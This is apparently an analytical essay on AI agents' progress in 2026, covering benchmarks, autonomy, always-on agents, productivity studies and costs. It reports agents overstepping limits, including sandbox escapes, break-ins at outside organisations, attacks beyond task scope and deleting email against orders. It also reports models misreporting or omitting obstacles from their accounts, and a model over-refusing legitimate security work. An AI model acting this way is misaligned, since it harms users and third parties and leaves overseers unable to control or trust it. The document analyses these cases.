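Claude Opus 4.8 had the best result in the paper, completing 20.6% of the tasks in full, with a partial score of 54.8%. According to Epoch AI, an agent completes a task in full only if it passes every checkpoint, and tasks have about 27 checkpoints on average. The partial score is the average share of checkpoints it passes. If all 27 checkpoints carried equal weight, a claim with only the amount wrong would earn 96% in partial credit, even though the finance department would reject it.

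OpenAI reports partial scores of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra and 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its announcement gives no full-completion score for Astra, so Astra's result can't be compared directly with Opus 4.8's full-completion score of 20.6%.

Both scores are available for several other recent systems. Snorkel AI, which helped develop the test, publishes the *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1, and Steel.dev collects results that companies have published elsewhere.

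| System | Source of the scores | Completed in full | Partial score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | *OSWorld 2.0* | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Snorkel AI | 27.3% | 62.7% |
| Simular Sai | Steel.dev | 28.3% | 73.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, lower entry | Snorkel AI | 31.4% | 68.3% |
| Claude Opus 5, higher entry | Snorkel AI | 44.3% | 77.7% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Snorkel AI | 39.3% | 69.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 41.7% | 77.9% |

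These rows are only roughly comparable, because the test's tasks and grading changed in August and Anthropic ran its model with further corrections. The two entries for Claude Opus 5 differ by 13 points at the same effort setting, which is more than the gap between Opus 4.8 and the lower entry. Still, all the later systems did better than Opus 4.8, and the best models now seem to complete between 30% and 45% of the tasks.

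Astra probably completes 28% to 39% of the tasks in full, since that is the range for other systems with partial scores between 68% and 74%. The estimate is rough because OpenAI used only the tasks that work without internet access, which may be easier or harder than the rest.

Agents have also become faster. OpenAI reports that, in simulations of running time, Astra took about 40 minutes per task and GPT-5.6 Sol about 75. A skilled person typically needs about 96 minutes, but neither agent's figure includes the time a person spends checking and correcting the result.

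### Clicking is no longer the main difficulty

Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, examined 150 runs scored as failures on five tests. They found that 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong, because the agent had succeeded or the task was impossible. For runs from OSWorld-Verified, the figure was 17.5%. One task asked for the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery. The audit covered only failures, so it doesn't measure how often a scoring script passed bad work.

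In the runs that really had failed, the first decisive mistake was more often in planning or checking than in carrying out an action. An agent might base a plan on a menu that didn't exist, or repeat a click without noticing that nothing had happened.

*OSWorld 2.0* reports a similar pattern on longer tasks. Agents could usually operate the programs, but they forgot limits the user had set, missed information that arrived partway through, guessed when they should have asked, and skipped the final check. Every model spent less than 7% of its effort on recovering from mistakes.

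Models have also become much better at finding the right button. On ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether a model can locate a control in a screenshot of professional software, OpenAI reports 92.7% for Astra and 76.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still misses about one control in fourteen, which would make most long jobs fail if agents couldn't recover from a miss. But an agent that checks the screen after each click can close a wrong window and try again.

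More accurate clicking would therefore add little by itself. Better planning, memory and checking would probably raise computer-use scores more than better vision would, because most of the remaining faults would also spoil a supplier comparison written from files.

### Patel's reasons for expecting slow progress

In his June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel doubted a forecast that agents would use computers reliably by the end of 2026. He thought computer use was about as advanced as language models were at the time of GPT-2, and he expected it to improve slowly.

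One was that feedback comes late. An agent may have to work for two hours before anyone can tell whether it did the job correctly, so developers learn little from each hour of computing. The results by task length fit this. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of the OSWorld 2.0 tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. Among the models the paper compared by length, none completed more than 10% of the tasks that take 137 to 163 minutes, and none completed a longer one. But this decline doesn't show that late feedback is the cause, because errors that compound over many steps would produce the same pattern.

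Faster agents also weaken this objection. A machine running around the clock can make 19 attempts a day if each takes 75 minutes, and 36 if each takes 40. Checkpoints can help too, as rewards for intermediate steps do on other long tasks, although the script can't score them until the agent finishes.

Patel also pointed to a shortage of training data, since the internet has an enormous amount of text but no comparable collection of recordings of people using computers. He acknowledged that text alone might teach a model a lot about how programs work, and that models might build their own practice programs. However developers dealt with the shortage, models passed the human baseline on short tasks within about a year. But those tasks mostly use common software, such as a browser, an email program and an office suite. A customs program with a few hundred users is harder, because a model is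 unlikely to have seen much about it in any form.

His point about the cost of images has held up better. Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per OSWorld 2.0 task, or about $350 for each task it completed in full. It wrote an average of 224,000 tokens (pieces of text) per task, which would cost less than $6 at the price of $25 per million that gentic.news lists. Most of the remaining $66 presumably went on what the model read, which includes screenshots as well as text.

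One developer's figures suggest that this cost is falling. Simular, which also helped develop the test, reports $15.70 per task for its Sai agent, according to Steel.dev. That is about $56 per completed task, compared with $64 for 1.6 hours of work by a person earning $40 an hour. The comparison leaves out the time needed to check which attempts succeeded.

Finally, Patel argued that even simple ideas take researchers a long time to get working, citing the interval between GPT-4 and o1. Scores on the short test nevertheless rose by nearly 19 points between Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Patel was too pessimistic about short tasks, but he wanted an agent that could do a small business's taxes from start to finish, including emailing people for missing invoices, as well as a competent manager could in a week. Agents still fail most two-hour tasks, so they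 are far from meeting that standard.

### Ways around the screen

An agent can bypass a program's screen by sending it a request directly. Many programs accept such requests through an API, and some now offer functions specifically for agents through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. If the expense website had such a function, the agent could submit the date, amount and receipt in one step, without the risk of misreading a form. OSWorld-MCP (2025) tests agents that can either operate the screen or call these functions, so they have to decide which to use.

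Coding agents do most of their work without using the screen, because code, commands and test results are text. They do the same in office tasks when they can. In the OSWorld 2.0 tests, GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, files and APIs. This worked well when a program stored its information in an orderly form, but badly when a rule appeared only on the screen. Claude Opus 4.7 divided its effort about equally between these methods and the screen, and was better at keeping track of information that appeared only there.

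Purpose-built connections to software can work well on moderately long jobs. Toolathlon Verified gives agents more than 600 functions across 32 applications, and its tasks took Claude models about 20 to 25 turns. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in 77.8% of attempts and completed 73.1% of the tasks in all three tries.

However, agents still fail most harder jobs even when they don't have to use a screen. AutomationBench places an agent in a simulated company with direct access to 47 applications. The agent has to find the right functions, follow company policies and ignore planted distractions, and it passes only if every required change is correct. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 31.4% and Astra scored 41.4%. The tasks differ from those in OSWorld 2.0, so the scores can't show which method is easier. But if screens were the main obstacle, agents that didn't need them should have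 scored much higher.

A connection built for agents can also be safer, because it can let an agent submit an expense claim but not approve one. An agent working through an employee's screen can click anything the employee can. In one OSWorld 2.0 run, an agent saw that the computer had about 398 MB of free space and then downloaded 372 MB of audio, which filled the disk. OpenAI reports large improvements in computer-use safety. On its internal test, where lower is better, Astra scored 2.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 22.0%.

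### How much work is still blocked

There is no direct count of how much office work stops because an agent can't operate a program. The closest figure is from *OSWorld 2.0*, which reports that 34% of the public tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a test built from professional work, list graphical software as the main tool. This suggests that agents could do most of the other tasks largely through files, code and APIs. But researchers chose these tasks for a test, so they aren't a representative sample of office work. The figure could also understate the problem, since a task done mainly in files may still end with filling in a form on a website.

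Better computer use also won't give agents access to every program. Some websites try to block automated visitors. In the audit by Dong and colleagues, the environment caused 5 of the 23 failures from a test on the open web, through obstacles such as broken search engines and CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to check that a visitor is human. An employer may also refuse to give an agent a login.

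For the programs that remain, the choice between screen and interface depends on how often people use each program. Suppose a connection to a program costs $20,000 to build and saves $10 per job compared with using the screen. The connection pays for itself after 2,000 jobs. That takes two months for a company that processes a thousand expense reports a month, but more than eighty years for a supplier's portal that the employee visits twice a month.

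Companies will therefore probably build connections to their busiest programs first, whether or not computer use improves. Reliable computer use would matter most for the many programs that are each used too little to justify the expense of a connection. It would also help small businesses more than large ones, because they have fewer jobs to spread the cost over and can't get the tax office or a large supplier to change its website.

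## Would agents that act on their own initiative be more useful?

An agent that could operate every program on the employee's computer would still wait for her to ask. If she forgets to bill a customer, the invoice stays unsent until somebody notices. A colleague with some initiative would spot the omission, prepare the invoice and ask whether to send it.

### Four meanings of autonomy

People call an agent autonomous for at least four reasons.

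| What the agent does by itself | In the supplier comparison |
|---|---|
| Runs for a long time | It works all night on the job she gave it |
| Chooses intermediate goals | It decides to look into delivery records before prices |
| Starts work unasked | It sees that a contract ends in March and begins a comparison |
| Acts without approval | It writes to a supplier for a quotation |

An agent can have any of these without the others. For example, it might read her contracts unasked but be unable to send a message, or work all night on a plan she wrote. Only starting work unasked is what people usually call initiative, but its value depends on which actions still need approval.

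*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. It ranks agents by what is left for the user to do.

| Level | User's role | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans the work and calls on the agent for help |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over any part |
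| 3 | Consultant | Gives preferences and feedback while the agent plans and works |
| 4 | Approver | Supplies passwords, resolves blockers and signs off important actions |
| 5 | Observer | Reads the log, and can only switch the agent off |

The essay argues that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. Developers can make a very capable agent consult its user before every action, or let a weak one run freely on simple, well-defined tasks. They could build all five of the essay's levels of autonomy with the same model and tools. Developers do have this choice, but an agent's capability still affects which level is worth choosing. The essay notes that at level 5, simple errors can compound with nobody there to stop them.

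The scale also doesn't measure initiative. At every level, work begins with a user's request, and the levels differ only in what happens afterwards. A level 1 agent may offer help unasked if it waits for the user's agreement before acting, and a level 5 agent may sit idle until someone gives it a job. A company that wants an agent to spot an unsent invoice unprompted therefore can't get one just by moving up the scale.

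### What a person gains by not having to ask

Before the employee can delegate a job, she has to notice that it needs doing and describe it. In the best case of the earlier eight-hour example, dropping the 15-minute briefing would make her 5.7 times as fast as she would be alone, up from 4.8. This assumes the agent can find out on its own what she would have told it, but her manager's reasons for wanting the comparison may not be in any file.

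Initiative makes a bigger difference to small jobs than to large ones. Suppose a worker needs two minutes to describe a chore to an agent and one minute to check the result. Any chore that takes her less than three minutes is then quicker to do herself. If the agent has already prepared the work without being asked, the limit falls to one minute, so the agent saves her time on a lot of office work, such as moving a meeting or chasing a late reply. The agent may also catch jobs she would have missed, such as sending an invoice, which is worth far more than the time it takes to write.

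But the agent will also prepare things she doesn't want. Suppose each suggestion takes her a minute to read and a good one saves her ten. She saves time overall if more than one suggestion in ten is good. If each one also breaks her concentration and it takes her another four minutes to recover, more than half have to be good. An agent whose suggestions improved from 40% good to 60% would then start saving her time instead of wasting it. Putting the suggestions in a single list each morning could do the same without a better model, because the agent would interrupt her only once a day.

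### What always-on agents do

OpenAI launched its always-on agents, called Dots, on 29 September 2026. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s Dots are always-on agents that can investigate, build, and act* (2026), each has its own cloud computer and can connect to more than 4,000 apps. In one of OpenAI's examples, an agent notices an unsent invoice and prepares it for approval.

OpenAI limits what its Dot agents can do unasked. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking* reports that during this "proactive research", a Dot can read the sources its user has connected and save private notes, but it can't message other people, change content through plugins or control a browser. Users can write rules about what a Dot may do alone, what needs approval and what it may never do, but these rules can't lift the limits on proactive research. A Dot can control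 a browser when a user assigns it a job.

Meta had released a personal agent called Muse about three weeks earlier. Hindustan Times' *AI agents are offering to run your life. Should you let them?* puts its downloads at more than five million, though downloads indicate interest rather than usefulness. Muse can make phone calls on some accounts. Gadget Flow's *OpenAI Dots vs. Meta Muse* reports that it called a reporter's dental insurer for him, got through a security question, waited on hold and then passed him to a staff member.

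Experiences with Dots vary. In Xataka's *Pedir las cosas antes de dormir y encontrarlas hechas al despertar*, a journalist who used one for almost a week reports a very high success rate and says the agent always asked before looking at private data. According to Gadget Flow, other early users complained that they had to coax theirs into starting and couldn't tell whether a silent agent had crashed. Some were also disappointed that the agent's background work was read-only.

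Reviewers mostly praise agents for doing work they had requested. The title of the Xataka article describes asking for things before going to sleep and finding them done on waking, which requires an agent to run for a long time but not to take initiative. The journalist does say that the agent volunteers information, such as an event its user might like or something it has learned about a job it had already finished. These benefits are modest, and none of the reviewers measured how much time the agents saved.

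Agents seem to be worse at choosing their own goals. In *Humans Are for Ideas, AI Is for Execution*, Moore (2026) describes giving an agent a new X account, full autonomy, and instructions to gain followers as fast as possible. It worked out when to post and wrote clean copy, but it had nothing interesting to say, and its posts musing on its own existence got 120 views. Moore, who writes for an investment firm, ran the agent on one of Anthropic's smaller models, so a stronger one might have done better. Still, the result resembles what OpenAI's researchers say about their agents' taste.

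### Staying within authorised scope

Initiative saves time only if the agent stays within its authorised scope, meaning the actions and systems its user or owner has permitted. If an agent's unrequested work saves an employee half an hour a day, but she spends half an hour a day checking its log for things it shouldn't have done, she gains no time. Unrequested work is also harder to check than work she asked for, because she has no request to compare the agent's actions with.

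Even rare breaches can cause trouble. If an agent takes 50 actions a day and oversteps once in every 10,000 actions, the employee will see about one breach every 200 working days. A company with a thousand such agents will have about five a day, and some of them may involve payments or customers' data.

In February, Fortune (2026) reported that early users often had to monitor always-on agents constantly once the stakes rose. Shyamal Anadkat, a former OpenAI engineer, told the magazine that most successful agents either had frequent human check-ins or did narrowly defined tasks. Willison reproduced a conversation in which an agent kept deleting a user's email despite several orders to stop.

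A user can also give an agent more permission than he realises. Engadget's *Don't let the adorable AI agents fool you* describes a man who had Muse sell some of his belongings online. When it asked for permission to send a message that included his address, he chose "allow always", expecting it to check with him each time. It sent the address to everyone who made an offer. A more obedient agent would have done the same, because he had given it permission, but a more considerate one might have asked again before giving strangers his address.

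A harder problem is that persistence makes an agent useful but can also lead it to exceed its scope. Suppose an agent is comparing suppliers when one supplier's website rejects its login, and a colleague's password is in a shared file. The agent could use that password to finish the comparison, but it would break the company's rules. Yet an agent that gives up at every obstacle is little use for long jobs. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, describes a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness" when a task runs into obstacles, in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

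Tests of autonomy can miss this. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes running an agent on a set of tasks without help, then gradually adding human involvement until its success rate passes a chosen threshold. An agent that borrowed the password would need no help and could earn the highest level. To prevent this, the test would have to count a job as failed whenever the agent broke a rule to finish it.

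### The failures of 2026 and what they cost

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a secure test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Bensinger, 2026, *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet*). The same month, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations during testing, according to CBS News. Although both incidents happened during testing, they affected customers in several ways.

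First, development slowed. OpenAI paused some development work for two weeks in the summer, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*. On 20 September an agent in training got past its restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI then stopped training its most capable models, evaluating them and running them with tools, as Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports. It resumed training after cutting off the models' internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Training offline may make it harder to teach agents to handle real websites, though OpenAI has not said so.

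OpenAI also restricted what customers could do. When it released GPT-6 Astra in September, it warned that extra security checks could slow or stop legitimate work, Bensinger writes. In one evaluation, Astra refused 91.5% of inappropriate cybersecurity requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Fortune (2026) notes that it might also refuse legitimate ones. That would make it less useful to security teams.

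Then OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Mint, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that in internal tests the model sometimes carried on without asking permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. It was less "lazy" than earlier models, which fits the trade-off Jain describes.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, so customers waited about two to seven weeks longer than planned for a new flagship model, though they could use GPT-6 Astra in the meantime. That loss is small compared with the growth in use over the same year. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company's new safety requirements slow releases, so similar delays may recur.

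### Did GPT-6.2 Astra solve the problem?

OpenAI's publications about GPT-6.2 Astra do not suggest a large improvement in behavior. According to the summary from OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment (acting as people intend) but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. Because the comparison is with GPT-6 Astra, it doesn't show how much the new model improved on the one OpenAI shelved.

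The omissions matter because poor communication was one of OpenAI's reasons for holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. If the agent couldn't open one supplier's price list and doesn't mention it, the employee may believe the comparison is complete. OpenAI says it has added safeguards against unauthorised actions, so the system as a whole may be safer even if the model behaves no better. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz finds the model highly intelligent but bad at working out what users want, and writes that "mission creep" is common. He describes the feedback he has seen as mostly negative, though people who write about a new model aren't a random sample of its users.

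Models' conduct doesn't seem to improve steadily from one model to the next, as scores on capability tests do. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 went beyond users' intentions more often than GPT-5.5, though still rarely. OpenAI also reported that GPT-6 Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to stay within its authorised scope, but GPT-6.1 Astra then fell short.

The results also depend on the setting. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran GPT-6 Astra in simulated cybersecurity work. The model went beyond its task and completed an attack on outsiders in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. This result and the improvement in computer-use safety that OpenAI reported for Astra can both be right, since a model may behave well with a spreadsheet and badly in a hacking exercise. In the institute's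 tests, the attacks became much rarer when the instructions ruled out anything not listed as in scope.

### Is trustworthy conduct the next threshold?

On one view, permission now limits the use of agents more than skill does, so trustworthy conduct is the threshold to watch. Dots are the clearest evidence, because an agent that can operate a browser when its user assigns a job is allowed only to read and take notes when it starts by itself, though the model is equally skilled in both cases. More trustworthy conduct could also bring a jump in usefulness, because that one improvement would let agents send invoices, book travel and answer suppliers unsupervised.

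The opposing view is that companies can use an agent without settling whether it is trustworthy, as long as they limit the damage it could do. For example, they could let an agent draft an invoice but leave an employee to send it with one click. OpenAI is testing specialist Dots agents for jobs such as procurement and invoice processing, each with its own identity and credentials, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Launches Autonomous AI Dots Agents For ChatGPT Users*. A company could give one of these agents access to its invoices and nothing else.

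Approving actions one by one often takes very little time. If an agent prepares thirty actions a day and an employee takes twenty seconds to approve each one, letting it act without approval would save her only ten minutes a day. Coding agents need permission far more often, so OpenAI has a second agent review Codex's requests to go beyond its normal limits, as the company describes on its alignment blog.

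Narrow permissions work less well when an action can't be undone. The man selling his belongings, for example, couldn't take back his address once strangers had it. Narrow permissions also make an agent less useful, since personal agents work best with broad access to a person's data and accounts, as The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s Dots explained* points out. Approval gives less protection if people stop reading what they approve, as many users of Claude Code seem to do. Limits can also fail, and after the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI concluded that it shouldn't rely on sandboxing (confining a model to a closed environment) as its only protection.

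The case for narrow permissions is stronger for most office work. An agent can produce much of this work as drafts, and a company can widen the agent's permissions one action at a time as it gains experience. Use would then grow gradually rather than jump when a model became trustworthy.

Trust matters much more when an agent has to deal with other people while nobody is available to approve its messages. If a supplier in another time zone replies at midnight with a question, an agent that needs approval has to wait until morning, and a negotiation with five such exchanges takes a week instead of a day. Drafting a reply overnight doesn't prevent the delay, because the supplier has to receive an answer before the work can continue. Wrong messages are also hardest to take back in these jobs.

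If OpenAI let Dots send messages or change files without being asked, and didn't withdraw that permission after the first few mistakes, that would be stronger evidence of a threshold than another rise in test scores.

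## Do better agents lead to more finished work?

Work often has to wait for somebody's approval, a colleague's time, a budget or a customer, and a more capable agent doesn't directly shorten these waits. For example, if a company's purchasing committee meets once a month and an agent finishes the supplier comparison on Tuesday instead of Friday, the company still signs the contract on the same day. If these waits are what now limits AI's usefulness, agents could improve a great deal without a visible jump in usefulness.

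### Slow adoption or missing abilities?

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their well-known 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that adoption will be slow. They separate inventing AI methods from building products, deciding to use them and reorganising work around them. Faster invention, they argue, does little to speed up the later stages, which depend on how quickly people and institutions change. They expect adoption to take even longer where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine. They don't claim that models are already good enough, and both worked on the Princeton study that found reliability lagging behind accuracy.

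Patel thinks firms hold back on using AI mainly because the models lack abilities. In his December 2025 essay, he argues that a model that could work like an employee would be easier to take on than a person. It could read all of a company's messages and files in minutes, and each copy could pick up what the others had learned. Office workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, so companies would gladly spend trillions on such a model. Anthropic's revenue run rate in May 2026 was $47 billion, less than half a percent of even $10 trillion.

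This is convincing for an AI that could do a whole job, but less so for one that can do two-thirds of it. A company using the second kind has to divide the job, decide who checks the agent's part and retrain the person who does the rest. Missing abilities can therefore cause slow reorganisation, which makes Patel's explanation closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's than it first appears.

Mowshowitz claims that existing systems are transformative. If he is right, AI could become much more useful over several years without any new capabilities, as firms learn to use the models they have.

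If adoption is the limit, people should get more out of the tools the longer they use them, but if the agents lack abilities they need, they should fail even at organisations that do everything they can to help them.

### A company that tried to double its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers a goal of doubling their productivity within a year by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The company measured output in pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that a colleague normally checks before they are added. It paid for AI coding tools and set no limit on their use, which removed some of the usual obstacles to adoption.

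Developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase. Some of that increase may have had causes other than AI. After comparing each developer with colleagues in the same months, He et al. attribute a 1.46-fold increase to AI. Two other standard methods gave increases of only about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers think those methods understate an effect that grows with use.

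The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers don't seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain.

The timing fits slow adoption. Developers' output rose by about 12% when they first used AI and took around nine months to double. But the models were also improving during those months, and the study can't separate the two causes. When the researchers tested August 2025, a month without a major model release, they found a jump as large as those at the real releases.

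Within the company, however, AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, a gain too small to distinguish from zero. Slow adoption doesn't easily explain the difference, since the company had the same tools and the same target for both. Agents may do worse in old code because it often depends on decisions that nobody wrote down, which they would have to learn. The newer repositories also use more modern technology, which could account for some of the difference.

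Developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, so the size of the effect remains uncertain. A randomised trial would avoid this problem, and METR has tried two. In the first, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use the AI tools of early 2025. In the second, which began that August, METR again randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI. METR (2026) reports that ten developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and 47 new ones took 4% less. Both confidence intervals include no effect.

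METR considers these new results unreliable because many developers didn't want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the trial to avoid doing them without AI, and others declined to take part. One developer finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. Some also ran several agents at once and couldn't say how long each task had taken. METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger than it measured, but its data are very weak evidence of how much larger.

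### Who checks the extra work?

At the company that tried to double its output, total pull requests rose 3.1-fold because the number of developers also grew. The number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated review | 19% | 84% |

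Human attention seems to have stayed nearly fixed. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month and approved most of the extra ones without comment. The share of pull requests with no human review rose from 11% to 32%. Because the number of pull requests also tripled, roughly nine times as many changes went in each month without a person looking at them.

He and colleagues found no sudden harm from this. Developers didn't undo a larger share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These measures would miss problems that build up slowly, such as code that no one on staff understands any more. Much of the earlier human review may also never have caught anything important.

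Open-source projects show a weaker form of the same pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers pull requests from 224 organisations that develop AI or have notable AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests that did show signs of AI. That gap disappears when the analysis weights by contributor, so a few very active people may account for it. Among "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents at once, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

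### From code to software that people use

Even code that passes review may never reach a user. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when undetected AI use was less likely. The table shows the combined effect of adopting autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

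| Output per developer | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180% and releases by 30%. Demirer and colleagues explain the difference with a model in which each stage combines the output of the one before with human work, such as reviewing and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for human work. If code and human work both start at 1 and count equally (an assumption made here only to keep the numbers simple), a single stage produces:

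output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human work⁻³)^(−1/3)

Doubling the code raises output by 21%, and even unlimited code raises it by only 26%, because the human work then limits output. In this model, a programming agent could improve for years with almost no effect on releases. But output would double if the human work doubled along with the code, or if an agent took over half of that work.

The gains shrink again when the software reaches the public. The researchers tracked four marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play. The number of new apps had risen broadly since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of the four. A growing share of new apps didn't attract even a modest number of users. Either the additional apps were poor, which better agents could fix, or people have only so much time to discover and try new ones, which better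 agents could not change.

Much of the benefit could be missing from these figures because the study leaves out software that companies write for themselves. For example, an agent that automates one firm's invoices may be very useful without appearing in an app store.

### Can agents complete whole paid jobs?

Some tests leave out the organisation and measure only whether a client would accept the agent's work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced one such test, made up of 240 real projects that freelancers had already completed, such as architectural plans, animated advertisements and data analysis. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the average cost was about $633, according to Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*.

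An agent receives the client's brief and files, then works without help. Three trained reviewers compare its result with the freelancer's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would find it at least as good. Scale AI reports 94.4% agreement among the reviewers. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

The best agent passed 2.5% of the projects when the test launched in October 2025. Less than eight months later, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported pass rates of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Part of the increase comes from a better harness, in which a second agent criticises the work and the first one revises it. The published results don't include models released since.

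The top success rate rose quickly, from one project in forty to nearly one in six, but the best agent still failed on about five in six. Managers' habits can't explain these failures, because no company had to reorganise anything for the agent to succeed. In the test's early results, the most common problem was poor quality, followed by missing or unfinished parts. In one of the newer results, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was crude and misshapen.

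The agents' success rate stayed flat or rose slightly as the time a person needed for a project increased, whereas in METR's programming tests it fell. Agents still couldn't do some jobs that are quick for people, such as transcribing music, but they finished some long ones in minutes. So a longer time horizon doesn't seem to be what agents most need for this mix of work.

The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing the human reviewers with an AI judge. The judge approved 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human reviewers approved 6.25%, so even if it recognised every good project, about two-thirds of those it approved were not good enough. It ranked the AI models in nearly the right order, but a client needs to know whether to accept a particular project. To catch a fault in a 3D model, the judge has to open the file in the right program and inspect it, and this kind of computer use is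 difficult for agents.

GDPval, OpenAI's blind comparison of work by models and by professionals, scores a model by the share of comparisons it wins or ties. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs a variant called GDPval-AA that ranks models against one another. On the second version of GDPval-AA, Claude Opus 5 scored 1,861 points, over 100 more than Claude Fable 5, according to *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse*. On the usual Elo scale, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons. This is clear progress between models, but the scores don't measure how often a client would accept either one's work.

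Both tests probably overstate how well agents could replace employees. The freelance projects exclude anything that requires talking to the client. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so high scores wouldn't mean agents could take over whole professions.

Epoch AI has tested models on something closer to a real job by giving them its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The models have to find the context themselves, and staff hold them to the same standards as a colleague. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored 65% on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, *We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026). Hong then tested six models, including the two that now lead Epoch AI's capability index, and none met the standard for an employee (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2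 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

This is good evidence for Patel's side. Epoch AI studies these models and was trying to automate its own work, so reluctance or inexperience is unlikely to explain the failures. But it is one small research institute, and work at 65% of an employee's standard may be enough for someone who only wants a first draft.

### What does a finished job cost?

The price per token for a model of fixed quality has fallen, but newer agents often use far more tokens per task. In *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), Zhu tries to measure the combined effect by multiplying each model's price per token by the number of tokens it writes on a fixed set of tests, then adjusting for quality.

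The central estimate is that the price per task rose by 0.31 a year on the paper's index from April 2025, but the interval runs from a fall of 0.61 to a rise of 1.45. Zhu concludes that the data don't show whether the price rose or fell. The calculation applies token counts from July and August 2026 to earlier months as well, and those counts cover only 14 of the 87 models that offered the best value at some point in the period. So nobody can yet say with confidence that finished tasks are getting cheaper, though individual models sometimes cost less per task. Claude Opus 5 cost an average of $2.03 per task on Artificial Analysis's general index, compared with $2.75 for the slightly lower-scoring Fable 5.

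Ord has asked whether the cost of agents rises with the length of their tasks, perhaps faster than the length. Suppose an agent does a one-hour task for $5, and each doubling in length triples the cost. A 16-hour task then costs $405, or about $25 for each hour of human work it replaces. A 64-hour task costs $3,645, or about $57 an hour. If a person would do the 64-hour task for $40 an hour, the agent's ability to finish it is worth nothing to an employer until the price falls. In METR's speedrun experiment, agents were better value than people only up to a certain budget, which is consistent with this pattern.

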